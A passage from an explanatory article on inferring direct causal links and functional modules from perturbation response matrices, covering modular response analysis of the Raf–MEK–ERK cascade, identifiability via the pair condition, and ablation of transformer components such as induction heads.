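# Finding functional modules in neural networks from their responses to perturbations

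## What a table of responses can and cannot show

Perturbation analysis is a way of finding out how a system works by deliberately disturbing its parts and recording what else changes. A biologist might delete a gene or block an enzyme with a drug, and a researcher studying an artificial neural network might switch off one of its components. The results of many such perturbations form a table called a response matrix. Each column belongs to one perturbation, each row to one measured part, and each entry gives the size of the change. Systems biologists have spent more than twenty years learning to infer from such tables how the parts of a cell affect one another. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks compute their outputs, now collect similar tables from language models.

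A large entry in the table does not necessarily mean that two parts are directly linked, because disturbances spread. *Integrating Bayesian variable selection with Modular Response Analysis* (Santra, Kolch and Kholodenko, 2013) describes how a change to one protein or gene in a cell soon spreads through the whole network, causing widespread changes that mask the direct connections.

### Direct and total responses

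The direct response, which biologists often call the local response, is the change that one part causes in another while all other parts stay fixed. The total, or global, response is the change in one part after a perturbation to another has spread through the whole system. *Causal Discovery of Linear Cyclic Models from Multiple Experimental Data Sets* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) explains that an experimenter measures total effects by intervening on a single variable, and direct effects by intervening on every variable except the one being measured. The second kind of experiment is rarely feasible in a cell, so biologists usually measure total responses and try to calculate the direct ones.

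Overall and direct effects can differ a great deal. Lin, Pan and Xue (2026), in *MR2G*, studied fifteen human traits and diseases, using genetic variants that shift a trait as natural perturbations. They estimated the overall effect of alcohol on stroke at 0.26, with a standard error of 0.09. After they accounted for routes through the other traits, the direct effect was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. They attribute the difference to drinking raising blood pressure, which in turn raises the risk of stroke. Neither estimate is wrong, but a doctor giving advice about drinking needs the overall effect, while someone mapping mechanisms needs the direct effect.

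### The linear steady-state model

The simplest model that connects the two kinds of response is

x = Bx + u.

Here x lists the activity levels of the parts, u lists the inputs from outside (including any perturbation), and B is a square matrix of direct effects. The entry of B in row i and column j is the direct effect of part j on part i, which is zero when no link runs from j to i. *backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) uses this model for systems with loops and sets the diagonal of B to zero, so that no part acts directly on itself. The equation describes a steady state, in which the levels have stopped changing. Real cells and neural networks are not linear, so in practice x and u stand for small changes around a starting state, and the model is only approximate, and less accurate for larger perturbations.

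Moving Bx to the left gives (I − B)x = u, where I is the identity matrix, and hence

x = (I − B)⁻¹u.

The model's response matrix is (I − B)⁻¹. Its entry in row i and column j is the total response of part i to a one-unit push on part j.

To see where these entries come from, put the right-hand side of x = Bx + u back into itself, as Lin and colleagues do. One substitution gives x = B²x + (I + B)u, the next gives x = B³x + (I + B + B²)u, and if the leftover term shrinks to nothing the result is

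(I − B)⁻¹ = I + B + B² + B³ + …

Each term covers routes of one length. I is the push itself, B holds the effects that travel along a single link, and B² holds those that pass through one intermediate part. *Interplay between Graph Topology and Correlations of Third Order* explains, for networks of neurons, that the entry of Bʳ for the effect of j on i is found by multiplying the strengths along each route of exactly r links from j to i, then adding up the products. A total response is therefore a sum over all routes, including those that go round a loop several times.

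Take three parts. Part 1 raises part 2 with strength 0.5, part 2 raises part 3 with strength 0.8, and part 3 lowers part 1 with strength −0.5. The matrix of direct effects is mostly empty:

| Direct effect on | from part 1 | from part 2 | from part 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| part 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| part 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| part 3 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The response matrix has no zeros at all:

| Total response of | push on part 1 | push on part 2 | push on part 3 |
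|---|---|---|---|
| part 1 | 0.83 | −0.33 | −0.42 |
| part 2 | 0.42 | 0.83 | −0.21 |
| part 3 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

The three links produce responses in all nine cells of the table because effects also travel indirectly. For example, no link runs from part 1 to part 3, yet the bottom-left cell is 0.33. The route through part 2 carries an effect of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Each further trip round the loop multiplies this effect by 0.5 × 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.2, so the total is 0.4 × (1 − 0.2 + 0.04 − …) = 0.4/1.2, or about 0.33.

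Keeping only the large entries does not separate direct links from indirect ones. Two links of 0.8 in a row produce an indirect effect of 0.64, more than twice the effect of a direct link of 0.3. Mader, Mader and colleagues (2015), in *Networks*, show the same problem for correlations, where the algebra is very similar. They simulated random networks of 80 nodes and 351 links with varying strengths, and found that the correlations from direct and indirect links overlapped, so no threshold could separate them.

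The path sum does not always converge. If the parts can be ordered so that every link runs forward, B is strictly triangular (all its non-zero entries lie on one side of the diagonal), the series ends after finitely many terms, and a unique solution always exists. With loops, a unique solution exists only if I − B has an inverse, which *Data-Driven and Cycle-Agnostic Covariate Selection for Nonparametric Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) checks for its simulated data. Even then, the series converges only if the spectral radius of B, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below one. *How Structure Determines Correlations in Neuronal Networks* (Pernice, Staude and colleagues, 2011) points out that either excitation or inhibition can violate this condition if it is too strong. When the spectral radius is just under one, long and very indirect routes still contribute a lot.

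The responses also depend on the kind of perturbation. The table above shows responses to a push, in which the experimenter adds one unit of input to a part that still receives input from its neighbours. Because of the loop, a unit push on part 1 moves part 1 by only 0.83. The experimenter can instead clamp the part, cutting it off from its inputs and fixing its value. With part 1 clamped one unit higher, parts 2 and 3 rise by 0.5 and 0.4, and the loop has no effect. Dividing each column of the table by its diagonal entry gives the responses to clamping. The same network therefore has two response matrices, which agree only where there are no loops.

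### Wiring and grouping

Researchers use response matrices for two purposes that are easy to confuse. One is to recover the wiring among parts that are already named, meaning which parts act directly on which others. The other is to group parts that respond alike, by comparing whole rows of the matrix.

Grouping is attractive because cells appear to contain modules. A module is a group of parts that performs a task together and connects to the rest of the system through few outputs. Santra and colleagues give the example of a receptor module, which contains all the reactions that switch on a receptor at the cell surface and has one output, the active receptor. *Mapping connections in signaling networks with ambiguous modularity* notes that a node in a wiring diagram can be a module. Modular response analysis, a method for calculating direct links from total responses, works at the level of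 modules, but the investigator chooses them beforehand, whereas the hope in grouping is to find them from the data.

Two parts can have similar rows without being linked. Suppose gene P switches on genes Q and R, each with strength 0.6, and gene S switches on P with strength 0.5. A unit push on P raises Q and R by 0.6 each, and a unit push on S raises them by 0.3 each. The rows for Q and R are identical over these two perturbations, yet neither gene affects the other. To find that out, an experimenter would have to push Q itself and see that R does not change. Linked parts can also respond in opposite directions, as in the three-part loop above, where part 3 acts directly on part 1 but a push on part 2 raises one of them and lowers the other.

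This confusion has caused errors in practice. *Revealing strengths and weaknesses of methods for gene network inference* (Marbach, Prill and colleagues, 2010) reports a blind contest in which 29 teams tried to recover the wiring of simulated gene networks from data that included a knockout of every gene. Eleven of the methods did no better, on average, than random guessing. The systematic mistakes included linking genes that merely shared a regulator (the fan-out error) and mistaking an indirect effect through an intermediate gene for a direct one (the cascade error). The best-performing method was more prone to the cascade error than its competitors.

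Grouping components by their responses is still useful, even though it doesn't show how they are wired together. Genes with a common regulator may well belong to the same functional unit, so a biologist looking for such units would want them grouped together. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) applies this reasoning to neural networks, arguing that if several components respond in a coordinated way to changes in the data, they plausibly share a function. Checking whether they do requires a different test from checking whether one component feeds another.

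### Identifiability, noise and compensation

Three difficulties stand between a response matrix and a conclusion about structure.

Identifiability means that the data, even without noise, fit only one network. Suppose an experimenter pushes only part 1 of a three-part system without loops, and sees part 2 rise by 0.5 and part 3 by 0.4. A chain from 1 to 2 to 3, with strengths 0.5 and 0.8, fits perfectly. So does a fork in which part 1 acts on both others directly, with strengths 0.5 and 0.4. Repeating the measurement will not distinguish the two, but pushing part 2 once will. Hyttinen and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, every link in a linear network with loops can be determined if, for each ordered pair of variables, some experiment intervenes on the first and measures the second without intervening on it. If any pair lacks such an experiment, then in the worst case two different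 networks fit equally well. One experiment may intervene on several variables at once, so six well-chosen experiments can cover every ordered pair among 20 variables. Choosing experiments for a particular network is harder. *Identifiability and experimental design in perturbation studies* (2020) addresses how to predict which combinations of perturbations will reveal which interaction strengths.

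Noise is the second difficulty, and calculating direct responses from total responses tends to make it worse. In the chain just described, the direct effect of part 1 on part 3 equals the total response of 3 to 1, minus the portion that travels through part 2: 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0. If the three values are measured as 0.44, 0.76 and 0.46, each within 10% of its true value, the same calculation gives about 0.09, which falsely indicates a direct link. Larger networks need many such subtractions. *Modular response analysis reformulated as a multilinear regression problem* (Borg, Colinge and Ravel, 2023) reports that the spread of noise makes the classical calculation difficult for networks of ten nodes or more.

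The third difficulty is that systems react to being disturbed. Feedback, a loop in which a part's output returns to influence it, can shrink a response, as the loop above shrank a unit push to 0.83. Compensation is a change elsewhere in the system that offsets a perturbation; in language models researchers call it self-repair. Either can make an important part look unimportant. In simulations of 100-gene networks, knockouts failed to reveal some influences. *Ensemble Inference and Inferability of Gene Regulatory Networks* traced about 90% of these failures to genes with several regulators, where the remaining regulators could make up for the missing one. Fixed wiring can also hide an effect. If part 1 raises part 3 directly by 0.4 and lowers it by 0.4 through part 2, the total response is zero despite three working links. Methods for inferring causes commonly assume that such exact cancellations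 do not occur.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model receives text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Most current language models are transformers. For each token position, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Components read from this stream and add their outputs back into it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's initial encoding and the outputs of all earlier components.

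The components are arranged in layers that run one after another. An attention head moves information between positions. At each position, it computes how much weight to give that position and each earlier one, gathers information from them in those proportions, and adds the result to the stream. The other main component, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on one position at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a non-linear function, and adds a fixed pattern to the stream in proportion to the result.

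The small transformer that Wang and colleagues study has two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Any second-layer head can read the output of any first-layer head, so even this model has 64 possible direct links between heads. But in a single pass through a transformer, no component can influence an earlier layer, so the wiring has no loops, and in a linear approximation B would be strictly triangular.

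Induction heads are a well-understood example of components working together. They continue repeated sequences. If "the cat" has appeared earlier in a text and "the" appears again, an induction head raises the probability of "cat". It relies on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, which adds to the stream at "cat" the information that the token before it was "the". At the second "the", the induction head gives high weight to the position that carries this information and copies "cat" from there into its prediction. The two kinds of head and the connection between them form a circuit, which is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers say carries out a given behaviour.

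Researchers usually test such a claim by ablation, which removes a component's contribution. They can set the component's output to zero, or replace it with its average over many texts or its value on another text. The choice affects the result. The component may never output zero in normal use, in which case later components receive an input unlike any in training. Using the average keeps the output's typical level and removes only what was specific to the current text. Using a value from another text isolates the difference between the two texts, so the result depends on which second text the researcher chooses.

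In the linear model, an ablation is a clamp, often a large one, so the linear approximation may be poor. Ablating a previous-token head also changes what the induction head does, so the effect on the model's prediction is a total response. In a neural network, unlike in most cells, a researcher can measure the prediction's direct response instead of calculating it from a table. To do this, the researcher records every component's output on the original text, ablates one head, and holds all the other components at their recorded values.

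## Recovering the direct links in a protein signalling cascade

Raf, MEK and ERK are kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins. Together they relay signals from the surface of a cell towards its nucleus. When a growth factor binds to its receptor, Raf becomes active and activates MEK by phosphorylating it. MEK activates ERK in the same way, and active ERK affects which genes the cell uses. Biologists had worked out this forward order by the early 2000s, but Sontag, Kiyatkin and Kholodenko (2004) noted in *Inferring dynamic architecture of cellular networks using time series of gene expression* that the feedback loops around such cascades remained elusive. Removing some ERK and watching how Raf responds does not show whether ERK acts on Raf directly or through MEK.

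Boris Kholodenko and colleagues introduced modular response analysis in 2002 to calculate such direct links from measured total responses. In *Untangling the signalling wires*, Kholodenko (2007) traces the method to metabolic control analysis, an older theory of how the enzymes in a metabolic pathway influence one another.

### From total responses to direct ones

The investigator begins by dividing the system into N modules and choosing one output for each, such as the concentration of active ERK. Call the output of module i xᵢ. Its rate of change depends on all the outputs and on a set of parameters p, which includes rate constants and the total amount of each protein:

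dxᵢ/dt = fᵢ(x₁, …, x_N, p).

A module may contain many other substances. At a steady state, the outputs and the parameters determine the levels of these internal substances, so the equations can be written without them.

The direct response coefficient rᵢⱼ is the percentage change in xᵢ that follows a 1% change in xⱼ when all the other outputs stay fixed and module i settles into its new steady state. If r₃₂ = 2, a 1% rise in the output of module 2 raises the output of module 3 by 2%. The total response coefficient, Rᵢⱼ = d ln xᵢ/dpⱼ, is the proportional change in xᵢ per unit change in the parameter pⱼ after the whole network has settled.

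The equation that connects them follows from the steady state. Since fᵢ equals zero both before and after a small perturbation of pⱼ, all the contributions to its change must add up to zero:

Σₖ (∂fᵢ/∂xₖ)(dxₖ/dpⱼ) + ∂fᵢ/∂pⱼ = 0.

Now suppose that pⱼ does not act directly on module i, which is the insulation condition. The last term is then zero. Replace dxₖ/dpⱼ by xₖRₖⱼ, and divide the whole equation by −xᵢ(∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ). The factor in front of Rₖⱼ becomes

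−(xₖ/xᵢ)(∂fᵢ/∂xₖ)/(∂fᵢ/∂xᵢ).

For k = i this is −1. For any other k it is rᵢₖ, because if only xᵢ and xₖ may move, this is the ratio of percentage changes that keeps fᵢ at zero. The result is the central equation of the method:

Σₖ rᵢₖRₖⱼ = 0, with rᵢᵢ = −1.

Moving the term for k = i to the other side gives Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ rᵢₖRₖⱼ, where the sum leaves out i. A perturbation that does not act on module i directly can affect it only through the other modules, and each of them contributes its own change multiplied by the strength of its link to i. The R values are measured, so each such perturbation gives one linear equation in the unknown r values. Module i has N − 1 possible inputs, so N − 1 suitable perturbations are enough to find their strengths.

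The experimenter does not need to know how strong each perturbation was because, as Sontag and colleagues point out, a stronger dose multiplies both sides of the equation by the same factor. This helps because measuring how much a drug has changed a rate constant inside a living cell is difficult, if not impossible.

When every module has a perturbation of its own, a single matrix formula gives all the links at once. Kahn, in *Introduction to Modular Response Analysis*, derives it by writing down the one case that the equation above leaves out. Perturbation i does act directly on module i. Let dᵢ be the size of that direct effect and D the diagonal matrix that holds these numbers. All N² equations together then read rR = −D, so r = −DR⁻¹. The matrix D is unknown, but every diagonal entry of r is −1, which forces dᵢ to equal one divided by the i-th diagonal entry of R⁻¹. Substituting this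 gives

r = −[diag(R⁻¹)]⁻¹R⁻¹.

To compute r, the investigator inverts the table of total responses, divides each row of the inverse by its diagonal entry and reverses the signs. In the linear model of the previous section, r is B − I, so its off-diagonal entries are the direct effects.

The derivation assumes that the network is at a stable steady state, and Kahn adds that each module must also be stable by itself. It also assumes that the perturbations are small enough for the linear approximation to hold and that each module influences the rest through one output, although Kahn notes that the method can work without this last restriction. For each module, the investigator needs N − 1 independent perturbations that do not act on it directly, meaning that no column of responses is a combination of the others. Choosing these perturbations takes some prior knowledge of the cell. Sontag and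 colleagues argue that biologists usually have this knowledge, since they may know, for example, that an inhibitor of a kinase in the cell membrane has no direct effect on an enzyme in the interior. The insulation between modules can still fail when an enzyme from one module stays bound to a protein from another.

### A worked example with feedback

Suppose that the cascade has three links. Raf activates MEK with r₂₁ = 1, MEK activates ERK with r₃₂ = 2, and ERK inhibits Raf with r₁₃ = −0.5. These numbers are invented for illustration. If each perturbation would raise its own module by one unit with the other modules held fixed, the total responses are:

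| Total response of | perturbing Raf | perturbing MEK | perturbing ERK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raf (1) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| MEK (2) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| ERK (3) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

All nine entries are non-zero, and ERK responds equally strongly to perturbations of Raf and of MEK, although Raf has no direct link to ERK.

To find the inputs to Raf, use only the perturbations of MEK and ERK, since the perturbation of Raf acts on it directly. The equation Rᵢⱼ = Σₖ rᵢₖRₖⱼ gives

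−0.5 = 0.5r₁₂ + r₁₃ (perturbing MEK),

−0.25 = −0.25r₁₂ + 0.5r₁₃ (perturbing ERK).

Doubling the lower equation gives −0.5 = −0.5r₁₂ + r₁₃. Subtracting this from the upper one gives r₁₂ = 0, so r₁₃ = −0.5. So MEK does not act directly on Raf, and ERK inhibits Raf with the correct strength. The same procedure gives r₂₁ = 1 and r₂₃ = 0 for the inputs to MEK, and r₃₁ = 0 and r₃₂ = 2 for the inputs to ERK. Perturbing ERK three times as strongly would have changed the last column to −0.75, −0.75 and 1.5, but the solution would have been the same.

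Feedback alone does not stop modular response analysis from working, because the method needs only the steady state and the right perturbations. It does not use the path sum from the previous section, which fails here because the loop is too strong. One trip round the loop multiplies an effect by 1 × 2 × (−0.5) = −1, so adding up successive trips gives 1 − 1 + 1 − …, which does not converge. The steady state still exists, and it is stable if the three modules adjust at equal rates.

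### Two growth factors, two kinds of feedback

PC12 cells, a line from a rat adrenal tumour, respond differently to two growth factors that both act through Raf, MEK and ERK. Epidermal growth factor (EGF) activates ERK briefly, and the cells multiply. Nerve growth factor (NGF) activates ERK for much longer, and the cells differentiate, growing extensions like those of neurons. Santos, Verveer and Bastiaens (2007), in *Growth factor-induced MAPK network topology shapes Erk response determining PC-12 cell fate*, used modular response analysis to test whether the links within the cascade differ between EGF and NGF stimulation.

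Santos and colleagues lowered the amount of each kinase with small interfering RNAs, short molecules that stop a cell from making a chosen protein. PC12 cells have two versions of each kinase: Raf-1 and B-Raf, MEK1 and MEK2, and ERK1 and ERK2. They treated each pair as one module and targeted both members together, so that one could not compensate for the other. They then added EGF or NGF and used antibodies to measure how much Raf-1, MEK and ERK carried the phosphate groups that mark the active form. They measured 5 minutes after adding EGF, when ERK activity peaks, and 5 and 15 minutes after adding NGF.

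Four independent data sets for each condition gave more equations than unknowns, so Santos and colleagues computed the best-fitting coefficients. To estimate how much measurement error might have affected the coefficients, they drew a million sets of values from distributions with the measured averages and spreads, and recalculated the coefficients for each set. The ranges below contain the middle 68% of the results.

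| Direct effect | EGF, 5 minutes | NGF, 5 minutes | NGF, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raf on MEK | 0.78 to 1.52 | 1.01 to 3.02 | 2.97 to 9.11 |
| MEK on ERK | 0.88 to 1.10 | 0.47 to 1.59 | 0.20 to 0.98 |
| ERK on Raf | −0.88 to −0.32 | 0.16 to 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.43 |
| ERK on MEK | −0.79 to −0.07 | −1.41 to −0.17 | −5.85 to −1.59 |
| MEK on Raf | −0.37 to 0.12 | −0.14 to 0.26 | −0.27 to −0.07 |
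| Raf on ERK | −0.02 to 0.21 | −0.45 to 0.88 | 0.69 to 1.43 |

The known forward links from Raf to MEK and from MEK to ERK appear in all three conditions, which is some evidence that the calculation works. The feedback from ERK to Raf is negative under EGF in about 96% of the recalculations and positive under NGF in nearly all of them. It is the only link whose range is entirely below zero in one condition and entirely above it in another. Many of the link strengths are much less certain than this sign. For example, the estimate for Raf's effect on MEK after 15 minutes of NGF covers a threefold range.

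For this one link, the raw responses agree with the calculation. Lowering ERK raised Raf's activity under EGF and reduced it under NGF, and Santos and colleagues remark that anyone who already knows the order of the cascade could infer the sign of the feedback from that. The calculation also estimates the strength of the feedback and separates the feedback to Raf from the feedback to MEK, which is negative under both growth factors.

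Several tests that did not rely on the matrix calculation also supported the result. When Santos and colleagues blocked MEK with a drug, Raf-1 no longer stayed active after NGF, as expected if its activity depended on a signal returning from further down the cascade. Positive feedback can also make a system bistable, with two stable states, on and off, under the same conditions. To test for this, they measured active ERK in about 100,000 individual cells at each dose. ERK activity increased gradually with the dose of EGF, whereas NGF split the cells into a low group and a high group with nothing in between.

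A bistable switch should also stay on after the signal has gone. After antibodies neutralised the growth factor, ERK activity fell to almost zero in cells given EGF, but 38% of it remained in cells given NGF. To rule out receptors still signalling from inside the cell, Santos and colleagues blocked the NGF receptor with a drug, and about 40% of the activity persisted. When they added the drug 3 minutes after NGF, before ERK was fully active, the activity did not last.

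In the most ambitious test, Santos and colleagues tried to swap the two cell fates. Earlier work had connected protein kinase C (PKC), an enzyme outside the cascade, with positive feedback from ERK to Raf. When they blocked PKC, NGF activated ERK only briefly and the cells multiplied. When they switched PKC on with another drug, EGF activated ERK for a long time and the cells differentiated as if they had received NGF. Switching on PKC without a growth factor did not have this effect, so the researchers concluded that PKC makes the positive feedback possible but is not itself part of the loop. They also lowered the amount of RKIP, a protein that makes it harder for Raf-1 to activate MEK, and again EGF made the cells differentiate.

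These experiments are strong evidence that the feedback differs between the growth factors and affects the cells' fate, but weaker evidence for the individual coefficients. Santos and colleagues calculated link strengths only for the three conditions in the table, so their evidence that PKC changes the feedback comes from how long ERK stays active and how the cells behave, not from a new response matrix.

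The experiment also doesn't fully meet some of the method's assumptions. ERK activity under EGF is at a peak after 5 minutes, not at a lasting steady state. Its rate of change is still zero at the peak, and Kahn notes that the derivation extends to such extremes. This would require all three kinases to peak at about the same time, and Santos and colleagues did find that the time courses of Raf-1 and MEK resembled that of ERK. The perturbations were also not always small. In one of the EGF data sets, knocking down ERK reduced active ERK by about 90%.

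Bistability also makes the coefficients harder to interpret, because the response matrix came from blots that average over a whole culture. If some cells are on and others off, a knockdown may change how many cells are on as well as the activity within each cell. The coefficients then describe a mixture of on and off cells instead of any single cell's steady state.

### What "direct" means when some parts go unmeasured

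The apparent direct link from Raf to ERK after 15 minutes of NGF is odd, because in the standard picture Raf reaches ERK only through MEK. Santos and colleagues suggest that another cascade may carry the signal from Raf to ERK. Alternatively, the link may appear because they measured active Raf-1 as the module's output. B-Raf seems to be the main activator of MEK under NGF, so active Raf-1 alone may not represent everything the Raf module does.

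Even a correct coefficient describes a link that is direct only with respect to the chosen modules. Kholodenko stresses that the inferred connections may run through unmeasured proteins, known or unknown. For instance, earlier work showed that the negative feedback under EGF operates through the protein SOS, which is outside the three modules. This route appears in the calculation as a single link from ERK to Raf.

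*Learning Linear Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables* (Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer, 2012) shows what happens to such links in a linear network. In one example, variable 1 affects variable 2 directly with strength −0.7. It also affects variable 3 with strength −0.8, and variable 3 affects variable 2 with strength 0.8. An investigator who cannot observe variable 3 will find a direct effect of −0.7 + (−0.8 × 0.8) = −1.34. The investigator can use this number to predict correctly how variable 2 responds when someone sets variable 1, but part of the effect passes through variable 3, which is missing from the diagram. The method therefore remains valid when intermediates are unmeasured, but its arrows can include indirect effects that pass through them.

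### The cost of a missing perturbation

Suppose that the knockdown of ERK in the worked example had failed, so that the last column of the table is missing. Only one equation about the inputs to Raf remains:

−0.5 = 0.5r₁₂ + r₁₃.

The true values r₁₂ = 0 and r₁₃ = −0.5 satisfy it. The values r₁₂ = −1 and r₁₃ = 0 also satisfy it, and describe a cell in which MEK inhibits Raf and ERK does not act on Raf. In a third solution, r₁₂ = 1 and r₁₃ = −1, MEK activates Raf, so the remaining data do not determine even the sign of MEK's effect. Choosing the network with the fewest links does not help, because the first two solutions each have one link into Raf. Similarly, in the PC12 experiment, responses to knockdowns of only Raf and MEK could not have shown whether the feedback to Raf came from ERK or from MEK.

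The inputs to MEK can't be determined either. The perturbation of Raf gives 0.5 = 0.5r₂₁ + r₂₃, which fits the true activation by Raf but also fits a network in which ERK activates MEK with strength 0.5 and Raf has no effect on it. The inputs to ERK can still be recovered, because calculating them requires only the perturbations of Raf and MEK. Losing the perturbation of one node therefore makes the estimated inputs to every other node ambiguous, but doesn't affect the estimates for that node's own inputs.

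Sontag and colleagues give a general rule for a network of N nodes. To determine the inputs to node i from steady states, an experimenter must perturb every other node, separately or in combination, in at least N − 1 experiments that do not act directly on i. The same experiment can serve for many nodes, so N perturbations with one target each are enough for the whole network. Prior knowledge further reduces the number of experiments needed. If a biologist knows that MEK does not act on Raf, then r₁₂ = 0, and the one remaining equation gives r₁₃ = −0.5.

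More perturbations of the same nodes do not replace the missing one, because every perturbation of MEK, whatever its strength, produces a multiple of the same column and hence the same equation. Sontag and colleagues got around this by following the responses over time. Before the network settles, two perturbations of a single node can have differently shaped effects, for example when one drug lowers an enzyme's maximum speed and another weakens its binding to its target. They proved that in general N such perturbations, even if they all act on one node, determine the inputs to any node that they do not directly affect.

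Time courses also reveal the rates themselves, while steady-state data can reveal only the ratios rᵢⱼ. This is because multiplying fᵢ by a constant changes how fast module i responds but not its steady state.

Sontag and colleagues tested the approach on computer models, including one of a three-level kinase cascade with two feedback loops. Using perturbations of 5%, 25% and even 50%, they recovered the negative feedback with good accuracy until the system came close to its steady state. But the simulated measurements contained no error. The calculation depends on how fast a small difference between two time courses changes, and Sontag and colleagues did not determine how well it would withstand experimental noise.

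### The pair condition

Hyttinen, Eberhardt and Hoyer call the previous section's rule about ordered pairs the pair condition. It covers any mixture of steady-state experiments on a linear network. Their model is the linear one from that section, with random disturbances e in place of the inputs u. The model represents a hidden common cause of two measured variables as a correlation between their disturbances. In each experiment, the investigator clamps some variables to random values and measures the others.

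A set of experiments satisfies the pair condition for the ordered pair (j, i) if at least one experiment sets j and measures i without setting it. The order matters, because an experiment that satisfies the condition for (j, i) does not satisfy it for (i, j). In their paper on combining data sets, Hyttinen and colleagues allow each experiment to leave some variables unobserved. They add that measuring i is essential, since an experiment that sets j but does not record i contributes nothing for that pair.

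The sufficiency theorem states that covering every ordered pair determines every direct effect in B, given a mild assumption about loops. If all the experiments measure the same variables, the assumption is that I − B remains invertible whichever variables the investigator sets. If the data sets overlap only partly, the theorem requires the slightly stronger assumption that the effects along any set of routes from a variable back to itself don't add up to exactly one. Hidden common causes don't invalidate the result, because setting a variable at random removes the influence of its usual causes.

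The proof combines the results of several experiments to calculate the result of one that was not run. To find the direct effects on Raf, one would ideally set both MEK and ERK and watch Raf. Let a be the effect of MEK on Raf in that double experiment, and b the effect of ERK. Suppose the investigator has only set each one separately. In the worked example, dividing the MEK column of the table by its diagonal entry shows that setting MEK one unit higher raises ERK by 2 and lowers Raf by 1. MEK's effect on Raf is the sum of its effects through routes that avoid ERK and routes that pass through it, so −1 = a + 2b. Setting ERK one unit higher lowers both MEK and Raf by 0.5, so −0.5 = b − 0.5a. The solution is a = 0 and b = −0.5, the same direct effects as before. In a larger network, Hyttinen and colleagues repeat this step, merging experiments until they have the result of one that sets every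 variable except the one of interest.

When each experiment sets a single variable, their equations match those of modular response analysis, apart from the division by a diagonal entry. A knockdown does not quite fit their description of an experiment, because a cell with less ERK still regulates the ERK it has. *Combining Experiments to Discover Linear Cyclic Models with Latent Variables* (Eberhardt et al.), an earlier version of the work, also allows "soft" interventions, which influence a variable without cutting it off from its other causes.

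Hyttinen and colleagues prove the necessity theorem, that in the worst case a single missing pair leaves two networks indistinguishable, by constructing the second network. They change the link from j to i by an arbitrary amount δ, then adjust the other links into i so that all the available results stay the same. In the cascade, adding δ to ERK's effect on Raf requires subtracting 2δ from MEK's effect on Raf. With δ = 0.5, the link from ERK to Raf disappears and MEK inhibits Raf with strength −1, which is one of the false solutions found above.

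Under the theorem, some links into a node can remain determined even when one of its pairs is missing. In a four-variable example from Hyttinen and colleagues, no experiment covers the pair (2, 4). The link from 2 to 4 can disappear if the link from 1 to 4 changes to compensate and a hidden common cause accounts for the remaining correlation between 2 and 4. The link from 3 to 4 remains determined because variable 2 receives no input that would force that link to change. An investigator who does not yet know the wiring cannot rely on this, and Hyttinen and colleagues recommend treating all the links into a variable as undetermined if any of its pairs is missing.

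Hyttinen and colleagues proved that correlations among variables that nobody set do not help to determine B in their model, because each one adds an unknown covariance between disturbances. Stronger assumptions can make it possible to learn more. One is the usual assumption that effects never cancel exactly, known as faithfulness, under which statistical independence between two variables implies a missing link. Another option, when the data are not Gaussian, is to use their full distribution rather than only variances and covariances. *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models* (2026) gives a criterion for when two linear non-Gaussian networks, with any hidden variables and loops, still produce identical distributions.

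Assuming that a network has no loops is a riskier way to reduce the number of possibilities. Hyttinen and colleagues generated random networks of ten measured variables and compared their algorithm with one that assumes there are no loops or hidden common causes. On networks that had neither, the more restrictive algorithm did well, and it outperformed theirs when data were scarce. On the other networks it performed poorly and tended to get worse with more data, because it added false links to explain correlations it could not otherwise fit.

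Setting several variables at once can satisfy the pair condition with fewer experiments. With six variables, setting one at a time takes six experiments, but four are enough if they set variables {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5}, {1, 5, 6} and {2, 4, 6}. Each variable is set in a different pair of experiments, so for any two variables there is an experiment that sets the first and leaves the second free. Choosing the experiment that covers the most new pairs of variables at each step may lead to five experiments instead. Hyttinen and colleagues report that setting several variables together also gives more accurate estimates for the same total number of samples.

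Using so few experiments is harder in cells. Mekedem, Ravel and Colinge (2022), in *Application of modular response analysis to medium- to large-size biological systems*, applied modular response analysis to systems with almost 1,000 components, using the large data sets that gene silencing and gene editing now make possible. In principle, thirteen well-chosen experiments could satisfy the pair condition for 1,000 variables. But each experiment would have to set nearly half of the variables independently of one another, in enough samples to separate their effects, and most perturbations of cells affect only one gene or a few. The count of thirteen also depends on exact measurements.

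## One kinase system, two perturbations, two different networks

When a perturbation is missing, several networks fit the data, and this is easy to detect because the equations have more than one solution. A perturbation that also acts on the wrong module is harder to notice, because the equations still have a single solution, which is wrong. Prabakaran, Gunawardena and Sontag (2014), in *Paradoxical results in perturbation-based signaling network reconstruction*, demonstrated this in a system whose wiring they already knew.

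They mixed purified RAF, MEK and ERK in a test tube with two phosphatases, enzymes that remove phosphate groups. The RAF was a mutant that is always active, so it supplied a constant signal. PP2A reverses RAF's phosphorylation of MEK, and PTP reverses MEK's phosphorylation of ERK. The only regulatory link between MEK and ERK runs from MEK to ERK, and with so few ingredients in the tube, no unknown protein could carry a signal back.

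Prabakaran and colleagues treated MEK and ERK as two modules. The output of each was the total amount of its phosphorylated form, whether free or bound to another protein. They perturbed the MEK module by varying total MEK, and the ERK module by varying either total ERK or the amount of PTP. With only two modules, the response equations give the direct effect of ERK on MEK as the change in MEK's output divided by the change in ERK's output. This ratio was positive when they varied total ERK, so ERK appeared to activate MEK, but negative when they varied PTP, so ERK appeared to inhibit MEK.

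### A complex that belongs to both modules

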